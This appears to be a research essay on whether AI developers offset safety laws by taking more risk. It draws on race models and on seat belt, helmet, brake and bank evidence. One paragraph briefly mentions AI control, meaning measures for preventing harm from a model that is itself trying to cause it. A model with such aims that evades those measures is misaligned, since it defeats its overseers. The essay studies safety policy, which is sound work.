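Hollow compliance and offsetting can look identical from the outside. Suppose a system carries 10 units of risk and regulators expect a filter to cut this by 40 percent, to 6. A year later the risk is 9.5. The filter may block only 5 percent of the risk, with nothing else changed. Or it may block 40 percent as expected, while the developer has expanded the system's use and autonomy enough to raise the unfiltered risk to 15.8, 60 percent of which is about 9.5. The offset rate is 0 in the first case and about 0.88 in the second.

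Telling them apart requires testing the filter while holding everything else constant, for example by sending the same dangerous requests to the same model with the filter on and off. If the filter makes little difference, the compliance is hollow. If it works but the overall risk has barely fallen, the next thing to examine is the developer's free margins, such as the time between finishing a model and releasing it, or the hours a system works between human checks.

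The causes can also occur together. If the filter cuts the risk only to 8 and the developer's new behaviour raises it to 9, half of the expected 4-unit reduction is lost to a weak filter and a quarter to offsetting. A researcher who attributed the whole shortfall to offsetting would report a rate of 0.75 instead of 0.25. Regulators might then restrict releases when they would gain more from a better filter.

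Timing can also help distinguish a hollow measure from offsetting. A hollow measure falls short from the first day, while offsetting should appear mostly with the next release, because a developer needs time to notice a real gain and change its plans. SB 53 has had little time to produce such evidence. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

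Illinois's audits will help from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. But a developer with a weak framework can still pass an audit, and employees are better placed than auditors to know which safeguards have no effect. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover staff who report such lies.

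Better verification would reduce hollow compliance, but it could increase offsetting. A filter with a measured success rate gives managers a gain they can see and trust, which meets two of Hedlund's conditions. Shlegeris favours *AI control*, methods for preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, partly because outsiders can evaluate them more reliably than a model's intentions. A developer could conclude from the same evaluation that it is safe to give the model more autonomy. A regulator that requires proof that a safeguard works therefore has more reason to watch what the developer does afterwards.

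## Whether it matters that a law binds competitors too

A safeguard can put a developer behind its rivals. If new tests delay its model by two months and nobody else runs them, the rivals gain two months. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* calls this kind of disadvantage a safety tax, because money spent on safety can't be spent on performance, which determines how well a developer competes. If a law requires every developer to run the tests, they are all delayed and none falls behind.

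A developer that adopts a safety measure voluntarily falls behind its rivals and wants to catch up. A law that binds every competitor doesn't create this disadvantage, which suggests that developers will offset required measures less than voluntary ones. The opposing argument is that developers want to get ahead of their rivals, not just keep up, so they will compete through whatever decisions the law leaves open.

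A law is compulsory, because breaking it brings a penalty, and usually common, because it applies to all competitors. These properties are easy to confuse, but a measure can have one without the other. An industry pledge is common but carries no legal penalty, while a law that doesn't cover foreign competitors is still compulsory for the companies it does cover.

### The reward for a head start

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes compared with the others:

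chance = exp(−*κT*) / (sum of exp(−*κT*) over all three labs),

where *T* is the month in which a lab finishes and *κ* is 0.075.

When the three labs are level, each has a 33.3 percent chance. If one lab adopts a safeguard that delays it by two months, its chance falls to 30.1 percent, so recovering the two months would raise it by 3.2 percentage points. If a law delays all three by two months, each stays at 33.3 percent. But if only one lab then recovers the two months, its chance rises to 36.7 percent, a gain of 3.4 points. On this formula, a lab's motive to offset a law that binds every lab is about as strong as its motive to offset a safeguard it adopted alone.

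People may care more about catching up than about getting ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a developer that adopts a safety measure alone would offset more of it than one whose rivals face the same delay. But a game played by individuals is only weak evidence about companies.

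In Gan's full model, three labs each divide their computing power between research that makes their models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab puts all three out of business. At the start, each lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and the chance of a catastrophe over 18 months is 75 percent.

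Gan then requires every lab to spend 25 percent on safety. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent, the model's formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 46 percent. Instead they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. The offset rate is about 0.26, even though the rule binds every lab. The calculation doesn't cover a lab that adopts the share voluntarily, so the two cases can't be compared.

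The labs speed up because the rule doesn't change what they gain from speed. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Of that amount, 0.075 makes up for the lab's lower chance of winning the prize, 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, and 0.0025 makes up for receiving its income later. None of these amounts depends on how much safety research the law requires.

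A common limit on speed works much better in the model. The best capability research share for the three labs together is 0.06 percent, which lowers the risk to 6 percent. If one lab alone adopts that share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls only to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common limit. The limit also has to be compulsory, because each lab would gain by breaking a shared promise to go slowly. Gan concludes that the White House Accord does not slow the race, and that turning its audits into law would still let each lab choose its own speed.

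Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates. The offset is probably too large because the model gives no value to income from customers, so under the stricter safety rule the labs stop serving customers altogether. A company that needs revenue would have less computing power to move into capability research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Such firms could gain from a rule that restrained all of them.

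Developers can also share a safeguard that no law requires. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance, and that researchers share with all relevant companies and governments. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which draws on work by Trager, Emery-Xu and others, argues that safety research alone may not be enough. In its scenario, described earlier, companies offset such a breakthrough to outcompete their rivals. A footnote adds that worrisome risk compensation can also occur without competition, so removing the rivalry would not necessarily stop the offsetting.

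### Restraint without a law

Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Firms that can observe and respond to each other may hold back without any law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

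Suppose this risk is a constant *λ* per year. Two level firms at the threshold then do better by keeping pace with it than by both racing forever if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If *α* − *β* is 0.10 and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, pacing is better for both when the risk is above 5 percent a year. If safety advances at 80 percent of maximum speed, it is better above 2 percent.

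A firm might still prefer to race while its rival waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing, but not pacing, is an equilibrium when the risk is low. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour. Pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium when the risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. A firm that stops pacing may not keep its lead for long, because its rival races to catch up.

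In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. When the threshold rises faster, firms that keep pace with it develop faster too, but they add no risk because they stay at the threshold. Firms that are already racing can't go any faster, so they can't offset the improvement.

The restraint depends on both firms taking part, but not on a penalty. A law might therefore help most in the middle range, where it could get two racing firms to switch to pacing. Once both were pacing, neither would gain by racing alone, even if the law expired.

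Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because its rival responds later. Disclosure could therefore slow a race even without a legal limit on how fast firms develop AI. However, California's summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state confidentially, so rivals don't learn about new capabilities from them.

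### Rules for makers and adapters

A law can also cover only some of the companies that work on a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a maker, which builds a general-purpose model, and an adapter, which modifies it for a particular use such as medical screening. The product has two attributes, performance and safety.

First, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the maker, the adapter or both. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The maker builds the model to some level of performance and safety, and the adapter can improve it further. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

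The simplest version leaves out performance. Let the maker bring safety to *m* and the adapter bring it to *f*. The revenue equals *f*, so customers pay more for a safer product. If the companies split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

maker: *f*/2 − *m*²

adapter: *f*/2 − (*f* − *m*)².

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, the point at which adding a little more would cost the company as much as it would bring in. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

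Suppose the law requires the adapter alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, and the product was already safer than that. The maker can now do no safety work and leave the adapter to reach 0.49 by itself. The maker loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety cost. The table uses the minimum levels from the paper's examples and keeps the equal split throughout.

| | No rule | Adapter must reach 0.49 | Maker must reach 0.5 and adapter 1.0 |
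|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the maker finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Maker's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.2450 | 0.2500 |
| Adapter's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.2500 |

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the revenue split under the weak rule. The maker then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and brings safety to 0.245. The adapter raises it to 0.49, the same final level as before, and makes no profit. They also prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak rule on the adapter alone lowers safety.

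This is crowding out rather than offsetting, because the maker cuts its own safety work when a law makes someone else do it. Total safety falls, whereas crowding out with a single developer left it unchanged.

The third column shows why two companies might welcome rules that apply to both. Suppose the maker merely promised to reach 0.5 and the adapter merely promised to reach 1.0. Once the maker had reached 0.5, the adapter would earn most by stopping at 0.75, which would give it 0.3125 and the maker only 0.125. A maker that expected this wouldn't keep its own promise. A penalty for the adapter for falling short solves the problem, and both companies end up better off than without a rule.

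The gain therefore depends on enforcement as well as on covering both companies. A private contract with a large enough penalty could have the same effect as a law. The weak rule, by contrast, causes harm because it binds only the adapter.

When Laufer and colleagues added performance and solved 49,686 cases numerically, they again found weak rules that lowered safety and joint rules that benefited both companies. If improving both attributes at once is expensive, the companies specialise. If a rule binds only the adapter, the maker works only on performance and leaves safety to the adapter.

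These results concern business partners, not rivals. None of the three American state laws has the harmful form, since they bind large makers. The danger is greater for a law that regulates particular uses of AI but not the underlying model.

### Pledges with penalties

Developers can also make binding commitments to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) begins with a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them, which is cheaper and lets it advance *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

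In their main numerical example, *s* is 1.5 and the prize is worth 100 per round of an ordinary-speed race. The following are a developer's average earnings per round, excluding the small costs and income along the way.

| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both unsafe | 67.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 135 | 60 | 15 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

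When *p* is 60 percent, each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe. When *p* is 10 percent, both earn more by being unsafe. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent here. As developers copy successful strategies, unsafe development tends to spread when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. A rule is needed only when *p* is between 33 and 78 percent.

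A penalty for all unsafe development can help when the risk is 60 percent. When the risk is 10 percent, it slows development that would have benefited both developers by going faster, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. To avoid this, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) that rewards that speed up safe developers can avoid the problem.

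In the 2021 paper's model, the developers can instead sign a safety pact, which takes effect only if both agree. If one then skips precautions, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Nobody punishes a developer for refusing to sign, but a rival that was willing to sign will then skip precautions as well.

When *p* is 60 percent, a developer that signs with a willing rival earns 50, while one that refuses earns 30, so signing spreads. When *p* is 10 percent, refusing earns 67.5 and signing earns 50, so refusal spreads. The pact produces safety where the developers need it, and a regulator doesn't need to know *p*. It works less well when the punishment is weak, because some developers then sign and cheat.

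A pact that takes effect only if both developers sign it falls between a voluntary and a required measure, because developers are free to join but are penalized for breaking it. The penalty deters cheating, and the requirement that both sign protects a safe developer from an unsafe rival. A developer that made the same promise alone would earn nothing against that rival.

California's frameworks are also partly voluntary and partly binding, but a developer can weaken its promises without a rival's consent. The White House Accord is closer to the pact because several competitors signed it, but it lacks the pact's penalty.

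Two features of the model limit what it can show about offsetting. Each developer makes a single choice between safe and unsafe, so a safe developer cannot offset that choice by taking other risks. A disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When the chance of disaster is 10 percent, being unsafe earns each of the two developers an extra 17.5. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 175 in the same units, the expected harm would exceed that gain, and the penalty that looked like over-regulation would be justified.

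### Rivals outside the law

A law may not bind every competitor. The American state laws cover nearly every major developer, but they may not cover a competitor that stays out of those states' markets or a foreign government's own programme.

Rivals outside the law don't always take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that compete over a dangerous technology. In the model, a state that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the states are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable.

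If rivals not bound by the law do press ahead, a developer under the law faces the same disadvantage as a lone volunteer. A volunteer can respond by dropping its safeguard, and some developers' policies expressly allow this if a rival moves first. A developer that must keep the safeguard can make up for the disadvantage only through choices the law leaves open. A law that binds only some rivals could therefore lead to more offsetting than one that binds them all. This is an inference from the incentives, not a result of any of these models.

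## Evidence from people who chose protection and people made to use it

To compare how much willing and unwilling people offset the same protection, a researcher needs to measure each group's behavior both with and without it. No published study of drivers or mask wearers appears to have all four measurements. Most have two or three and rely on an assumption for the rest.

### How the two groups differ before any law

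Cautious people are more likely to wear seat belts voluntarily. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) describes a study on a Detroit freeway that recorded who wore a belt and how closely each driver followed the car ahead. Drivers without belts followed more closely and were more likely to be within a second of the car in front. Michigan had no belt law at the time, so a law could not have caused the difference.

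Science Serving Society collected seven estimates of how much more often unbelted drivers were involved in crashes and traffic violations. They range from 28 to 86 percent and average 53 percent. Four come from photographs of Michigan drivers, which researchers matched to the drivers' official records. The three lowest mostly concern crashes between two vehicles, where a careful driver can be hit because of someone else's mistake.

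A gap of this size can look like offsetting. Suppose all drivers stand in a line from the most to the least willing to wear a belt, with *x* running from 0 to 1 along the line. The chapter's equation for predicting the effect of a belt law amounts to assuming a crash rate proportional to

1 + 1.4*x*².

The least willing driver therefore crashes about 2.4 times as often as the most willing.

Belts reduce a driver's chance of dying in a given crash by about 41 percent. If a law raised belt use from 20 to 40 percent and everyone crashed equally often, driver deaths would fall by 8.9 percent. But the new belt users, who are between 0.2 and 0.4 on the line, are safer than average, so the equation predicts a fall of only 6.7 percent. An analyst who ignored selection would report an offset rate of 0.25, even though nobody drove differently.

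Selection has the opposite effect when a law makes reluctant drivers wear seat belts. Britain's 1983 law raised belt use from about 40 to 90 percent, and the new wearers included many of the drivers who crash most. The equation predicts that deaths would fall by 26 percent, slightly more than the 25 percent it would predict if everyone crashed equally often.

The actual fall among drivers and front-seat passengers was about 20 percent. That suggests an offset rate of 0.23, but observers counted belt use during the day, and fewer people wear belts at night. If true belt use was a tenth lower than the counts both before and after the law, the predicted fall is 21 percent, which would imply very little offsetting.

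### Non-wearers who had to buckle up

Researchers can avoid this problem by watching the same person drive with and without a belt. Janssen did this in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994) because the Dutch belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected. Habitual non-wearers drove an instrumented car along about 10 km of motorway twice, once with a belt and once without. Habitual wearers drove with their belts on. Both groups also made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle.

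In a follow-up, Janssen divided the drivers into four groups and promised one group a considerable reward for avoiding an accident for a year. All the drivers then repeated the motorway test. According to the summary in *Seat-belts and behavioural adaptation* (Reinhardt-Rutland, 2001), drivers went slightly faster and left less distance to the car ahead over the year after they switched to wearing belts.

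This is good evidence that people who would not otherwise wear a belt offset some of its protection. It doesn't show that they offset more than willing wearers, because the habitual wearers never drove without a belt. If they had, they too might have driven more slowly, perhaps by a larger amount. Also, an experimenter asked the non-wearers to buckle up, but they faced no legal penalty for refusing.

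Janssen's non-wearers were new to the belt as well as unwilling to wear it, while the habitual wearers were used to it. Streff's *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (1986) provides some evidence that being new to a belt matters. Psychology students drove a go-kart around a clay track for two sets of 15 laps. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a belt throughout, to go without one throughout, or to start or stop wearing one halfway through.

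The students who switched from no belt to a belt then drove faster, compared with students who never switched and those who took the belt off. A comparison between belted and unbelted students found no difference. Streff suggested that a belt makes people feel safer when they can compare driving with and without it. If so, a volunteer who has just started wearing a belt should respond much like a driver newly required by law to wear one, which would support the view that legal force matters little.

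Science Serving Society gives reasons to doubt the effect. In the published version of the experiment, the students who put a belt on halfway through were the slowest group on every lap, even with the belt on, and much of their gain in speed came several laps after they fastened it. The chapter concludes that wearing a belt changed speed by 2 percent at most, and questions whether slow laps in a go-kart are good evidence about ordinary driving.

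A year may also be too short to see the full response. Reinhardt-Rutland argues that unbelted drivers learn to drive more carefully because sharp braking throws them towards the dashboard and frightens them. Their careful habits fade only slowly once they start wearing belts and no longer get this fright. Drivers who have always worn belts never learn caution this way. If this is right, offsetting could grow for many years after a seat-belt law, whether or not drivers wanted to wear belts.

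### What drivers did after a belt law

One study tried to isolate the behaviour of drivers who wore seat belts only because of a law. According to Science Serving Society, researchers measured how closely drivers followed the car ahead in Michigan in 1978 and in Ontario in 1980. Michigan had no belt law, and 14 percent of drivers there wore belts. In Ontario, belt use had risen from 14 percent before its law to 51 percent. Presumably, then, 37 of every 100 Ontario drivers wore belts because of the law, which is nearly three quarters of those who wore them.

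The researchers assumed that Ontario drivers had behaved like Michigan drivers before the law, which nobody could check afterward. On that assumption, they found no sign that drivers compelled to wear seat belts had begun to follow other cars more closely, and weak evidence that they had become more careful.

O'Neill and colleagues, and Lund and Zador, used a stronger design in Canada. They compared drivers in Newfoundland, before and after its belt law, with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law during the study. They measured speed, the distance to the car ahead, the gaps drivers accepted when turning, and their response to yellow lights. None of these became riskier after the law. In England, drivers took sharp curves significantly more slowly eight to nine months after England's belt law than a year earlier, and other measures did not change.

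These roadside averages include drivers who already wore belts and drivers who still refused. If the law led 40 percent of drivers to start wearing belts and each of them drove 2 percent faster, average speed would rise by only 0.8 percent, which is easy to miss. The Newfoundland result is therefore better evidence against a large response than against a small one.

*Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* makes a similar argument about the size of the response. A new belt wearer's rate of severe crashes would have to rise by 72 percent for her risk of death to stay the same. The chapter argues that insurers would long since have noticed a rise even a fifth as large, about 15 percent, which corresponds to an offset rate of about 0.2. If the argument is right, the offset rate for people compelled to wear belts is below 0.2.

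A rate near 0 among compelled wearers is evidence against the view that people offset required protection more than voluntary protection. That view could hold for belts only if volunteers had a negative rate, meaning that they became more careful after putting belts on. A low rate among compelled wearers is consistent with both of the other views, so it doesn't help choose between them.

### Deaths outside the car

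A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so more deaths among them would suggest that belted drivers are taking more risks. Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data on all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their non-occupant group also includes motorcyclists.

People may wear belts more where driving is dangerous, which makes the effect of belts hard to measure. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav first allowed for lasting differences between states, such as weather and roads. They then used only the part of each state's belt use that they could predict from its laws, a method called *instrumental variables*. The method works if the timing of a law is unrelated to trends in deaths and the law affects deaths only through belt use. They found no evidence that rising deaths had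 led states to pass the laws.

The table converts their estimates into the change in deaths per mile driven associated with a 10 percent rise in belt use, for example from 50 to 55 percent of drivers.

| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for differences between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Allowing for lasting differences | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only belt use predicted by laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

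The top row links higher belt use to more deaths outside cars, but this apparent offsetting disappears once Cohen and Einav compare each state with itself over time. If the row showed the effect of belts, it would also mean that belts kill the people who wear them, which suggests that dangerous states had more belt wearers.

The bottom row is the most relevant here because it covers drivers who buckled up in response to a law. It shows no sign of offsetting, but a moderate offset remains possible because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in deaths outside cars runs from a fall of 2.8 percent to a rise of 2.0 percent.

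One version of the analysis gave a result that did not fit. States whose belt laws allowed police from the start to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, known as *primary enforcement*, had about 8 percent more deaths outside cars. The increase remained when Cohen and Einav accounted for belt use, so they doubted that belts had caused it. The increase disappeared when they measured the change in the death rate itself instead of the percentage change.

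*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The unexplained increase was no longer statistically significant over the longer period. Primary enforcement reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside them, with no clear increase even four or more years after a primary law took effect. This counts against the idea that offsetting builds up slowly, at least over that period.

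However, the result for the many states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement depends on the method. Under *secondary enforcement*, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the driver for something else. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, the move to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, but the unweighted estimates don't show this. Drivers who buckle up only after such a change have already ignored a weaker law, so they are among the least willing to wear belts. The weighted result is therefore the best hint in the belt data that unwilling people offset more.

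*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) notes that about a third of American motorists still didn't wear seat belts in 1995, when 49 states had laws requiring them. The drivers who objected most to belts are therefore largely missing from the evidence on how people drive when the law makes them wear one. A large AI developer can't ignore a law as easily as a driver can, so an AI law might bind even the developers that object most, and the seat belt evidence includes few drivers like them.

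### When compulsion begins or ends

US motorcycle helmet laws allow a test in the other direction, when a requirement is removed. From 1966, the US government made highway funding conditional on states requiring helmets, and nearly all did. Congress removed the financial penalty in 1976, and about half the states then repealed their laws. If riders had been offsetting the required helmets by riding less carefully, those who stopped wearing them should have become more careful, and deaths should have risen by less than the loss of protection alone would predict.

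Science Serving Society estimates that helmet wearing among riders fell from about 88 to 42 percent after states repealed their helmet laws, which should have raised deaths by about 18 percent. Deaths in the 26 states that did so rose by 25 percent relative to states that kept their laws, with a standard error of 4 points. Other researchers' estimates range from almost no change to a rise of 40 percent.

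The 25 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with substantial offsetting by compelled riders. Taken literally, it implies a negative offset rate. But repeal may also have made motorcycling more attractive, and more riding would lead to more deaths even if people rode just as carefully. The helmet-use figures are also rough, since surveys in city traffic found much higher rates than the crash records implied.

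Mask orders during the pandemic made masks compulsory for whole populations that had been free to choose, but the study by Yan and colleagues described earlier can't separate people who already wore masks from new wearers. In a small comparison by Garza and colleagues, some delivery drivers helped set a goal and others were assigned one. Only the drivers who had helped set the goal became more careful in other ways.

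### Devices that people bought

The evidence on antilock brakes includes drivers who chose them and drivers who did not. In a Munich study described by Science Serving Society, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. Drivers with the brakes had about as many crashes overall as drivers without them, with fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others. They seemed to take less care on snow and ice. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting the brakes to every German car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

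The taxi drivers' offset rate was therefore about 1 when measured by the number of crashes, but lower when measured by harm, because the added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Because assignment was random, riskier drivers could not have picked the cars with better brakes.

The German insurance records mentioned earlier show higher crash rates for cars whose owners had presumably chosen the brakes. These buyers appear to have offset more than the taxi drivers did, which fits the view that people offset chosen protection more, but the difference may only reflect selection, and the buyers were not professional drivers. The taxi drivers had not refused the brakes either, so their behavior doesn't show how unwilling users would respond.

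Many drivers also got early airbags by choice. Before federal law required airbags on both sides of the front seat in 1998, carmakers were steadily adding them to models whose buyers would pay for them. According to Maheshri and Winston's summary of their 2006 study with Mannering, riskier driving appeared to offset the technological effectiveness of early airbags and antilock brakes. The belt laws seem to have caused much less offsetting.

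The contrast appears to favour the view that people offset chosen protection more, but the devices themselves also differ. As noted earlier, drivers seem to respond more to better brakes than to protection in a crash, and fastening a belt may remind them of danger in a way that an airbag doesn't. So the higher rate for bought devices fits equally well with the view that the kind of measure matters.

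Maheshri and Winston have since argued that police reports on individual crashes, the most common source of data, can't settle such questions because they leave out everyone who did not crash. For example, a group of drivers without a device might have 100 crashes a year, 10 of them fatal. With the device, they might drive faster and have 120 crashes a year, an average of 7.2 of them fatal.

In the crash reports, the share of crashes that are fatal falls from 10 to 6 percent, a 40 percent reduction. But the number of fatal crashes falls by only 28 percent. The offset rate is 0.3, and all of it comes from the 20 extra crashes. A researcher who compares only drivers who crashed will miss this offset, even after accounting for their age, car and road.

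Maheshri and Winston also doubt the usual statistical corrections for selection. To separate the effect of a chosen device from the character of its buyers, a researcher needs a factor that influences whether people get the device but is unrelated to how much risk they like to take. Maheshri and Winston consider such a factor almost impossible to find in data on individual drivers. They have more confidence in studies of whole states, such as Cohen and Einav's, because these include drivers who did not crash. But such studies can't show which drivers changed their behaviour.

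They see more promise in a study of driver-assistance technology by Maheshri, Winston and Wu, which covers all vehicles and accidents. Manufacturers added the technology to different versions of otherwise identical cars at different times, so a researcher can compare versions that had it with versions that did not yet have it. Buyers still choose which version to buy, but the timing is less likely to reflect their taste for risk. If a government later required the technology in every car, such data could help compare drivers who chose it with drivers who did not.

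The table shows which view each result favours, even if only weakly. "More if required" means that people offset protection more when the law requires it, "more if chosen" means that they offset it more when they choose it themselves, and "kind" means that the type of protection matters more than whether the law requires it.

| Study | Chosen or required | Offset found | Main threat to the inference | View favoured |
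|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen, belts | Required by the experimenter | Slightly faster and closer driving over a year | Habitual wearers never drove unbelted | More if required |
| Streff, go-kart belts | Assigned at random | Faster after putting on a belt, but no difference between groups | The group that put belts on was slow from the start | Kind |
| Ontario and Michigan, belts | Required by law in Ontario | None | Drivers in the two places may have differed | More if chosen, or kind |
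| Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, belts | Required by law in Newfoundland | None | Averages could hide a small response | More if chosen, or kind |
| Cohen and Einav, belts | Required by law | None clear | Imprecise, and many unwilling drivers never complied | More if chosen, or kind |
| Anderson and colleagues, belts | Required by law | None in most versions, some in weighted ones | Result depends on weighting | Mostly more if chosen, or kind; weighted versions, more if required |
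| Helmet-law repeal | Required, then chosen | None | Repeal may have led to more riding | More if chosen, or kind |
| Yan and colleagues, masks | Chosen, then required | More time away from home | Can't separate new mask wearers from existing ones | None |
| Garza and colleagues, driving goals | Chosen at one store, assigned at the other | None; those who chose became more careful in other ways | The stores may have differed | More if required |
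| Munich taxis, antilock brakes | Assigned at random | About 1 for the number of crashes | Professional drivers who had not refused the brakes | Kind |
| German car owners, antilock brakes | Mostly chosen | Possibly above 1 | Riskier drivers may have bought the brakes | More if chosen |
| Winston and colleagues, airbags and antilock brakes | Many chosen | Large | Buyers may differ, and so do the devices | More if chosen, or kind |

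## Evidence from firms and hospitals under safety rules

AI developers are organisations, which may respond to safety rules differently from drivers. The same driver fastens the seat belt and controls the speed, but in a company one department may run a safeguard while another sets the release date. If the second department never learns how much safety the first has added, the company has no reason to offset it. However, a company can also plan years ahead and calculate exactly how much risk a rule still allows, which few drivers do.

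Companies differ from drivers in two other ways. A company's owners share in the profits of a risky decision but can lose no more than they invested, so others bear some of the losses. Companies also keep records that regulators can inspect to limit offsetting and researchers can use to measure it, whereas nobody records how closely a driver follows the car ahead.

### Bank capital as a safety buffer

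A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from lenders and depositors. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and other assets, funded with $4 from its owners and $96 from lenders and depositors. If the assets lose $3, the owners bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else, but if they lose $5, the bank is $1 short. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital as a buffer against losses, and many banks choose to hold more.

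Capital affects how much risk the owners want. Suppose the bank can either earn a certain $2 or take a gamble that gains or loses $12 with equal probability. With $4 of capital, the safe choice leaves the owners with $6. The gamble leaves them with $16 or nothing, an average of $8, so they prefer it even though the bank's average gain from it is zero. With $12 of capital, the safe choice leaves them with $14 and the gamble with an average of $12. They now prefer the safe choice because they would bear the whole loss.

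More capital can therefore make owners more careful, which would be a negative offset rate. But capital costs a bank more than borrowing does, so owners who have to put up more of it may look for riskier assets with higher returns.

Ownership seems to influence which effect is stronger. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, showed that banks take more risk when shareholders have more power relative to managers. They also found that the relation between capital rules and risk depends on ownership, so the same kind of rule can be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another. Laeven (2011), in *Bank governance and regulation*, summarised the result by saying that higher capital requirements increase risk-taking in banks with powerful shareholders.

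Managers with more independence offset less, perhaps because they could lose their jobs and reputations if a bank fails, while investors can spread their money over many companies. But banks with powerful owners may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### A rule that ignores how risky the assets are

Before the 2008 financial crisis, European banks' capital requirements depended on the riskiness of their assets. Each asset had a risk weight, and a bank needed capital in proportion to the weighted total. In December 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed adding a *leverage ratio*. This rule requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's assets, however risky they are. The committee later set the share at 3 percent.

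Suppose a bank has $100 of assets with a risk-weighted total of $30. The risk-based rule requires capital of 8.5 percent of that total, or $2.55, and the new leverage ratio requires $3. With $3 of capital, the bank can raise its weighted total to about $35 before the risk-based rule requires more. Under the risk-based rule alone, that extra $5 of weighted assets would have required more than 40 cents of additional capital. The leverage ratio therefore makes the bank hold more capital, but also lets it take a little more risk without adding to that capital.

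Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, tested whether banks used this room. They studied 655 banks in the European Union from 2005 to 2014 and compared banks with leverage ratios below 3 percent, which would have to raise them, with banks above that threshold. Before 2010, risk trends did not differ significantly between the two groups. After the announcement, banks below the threshold increased their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. They also raised their leverage ratios by about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more.

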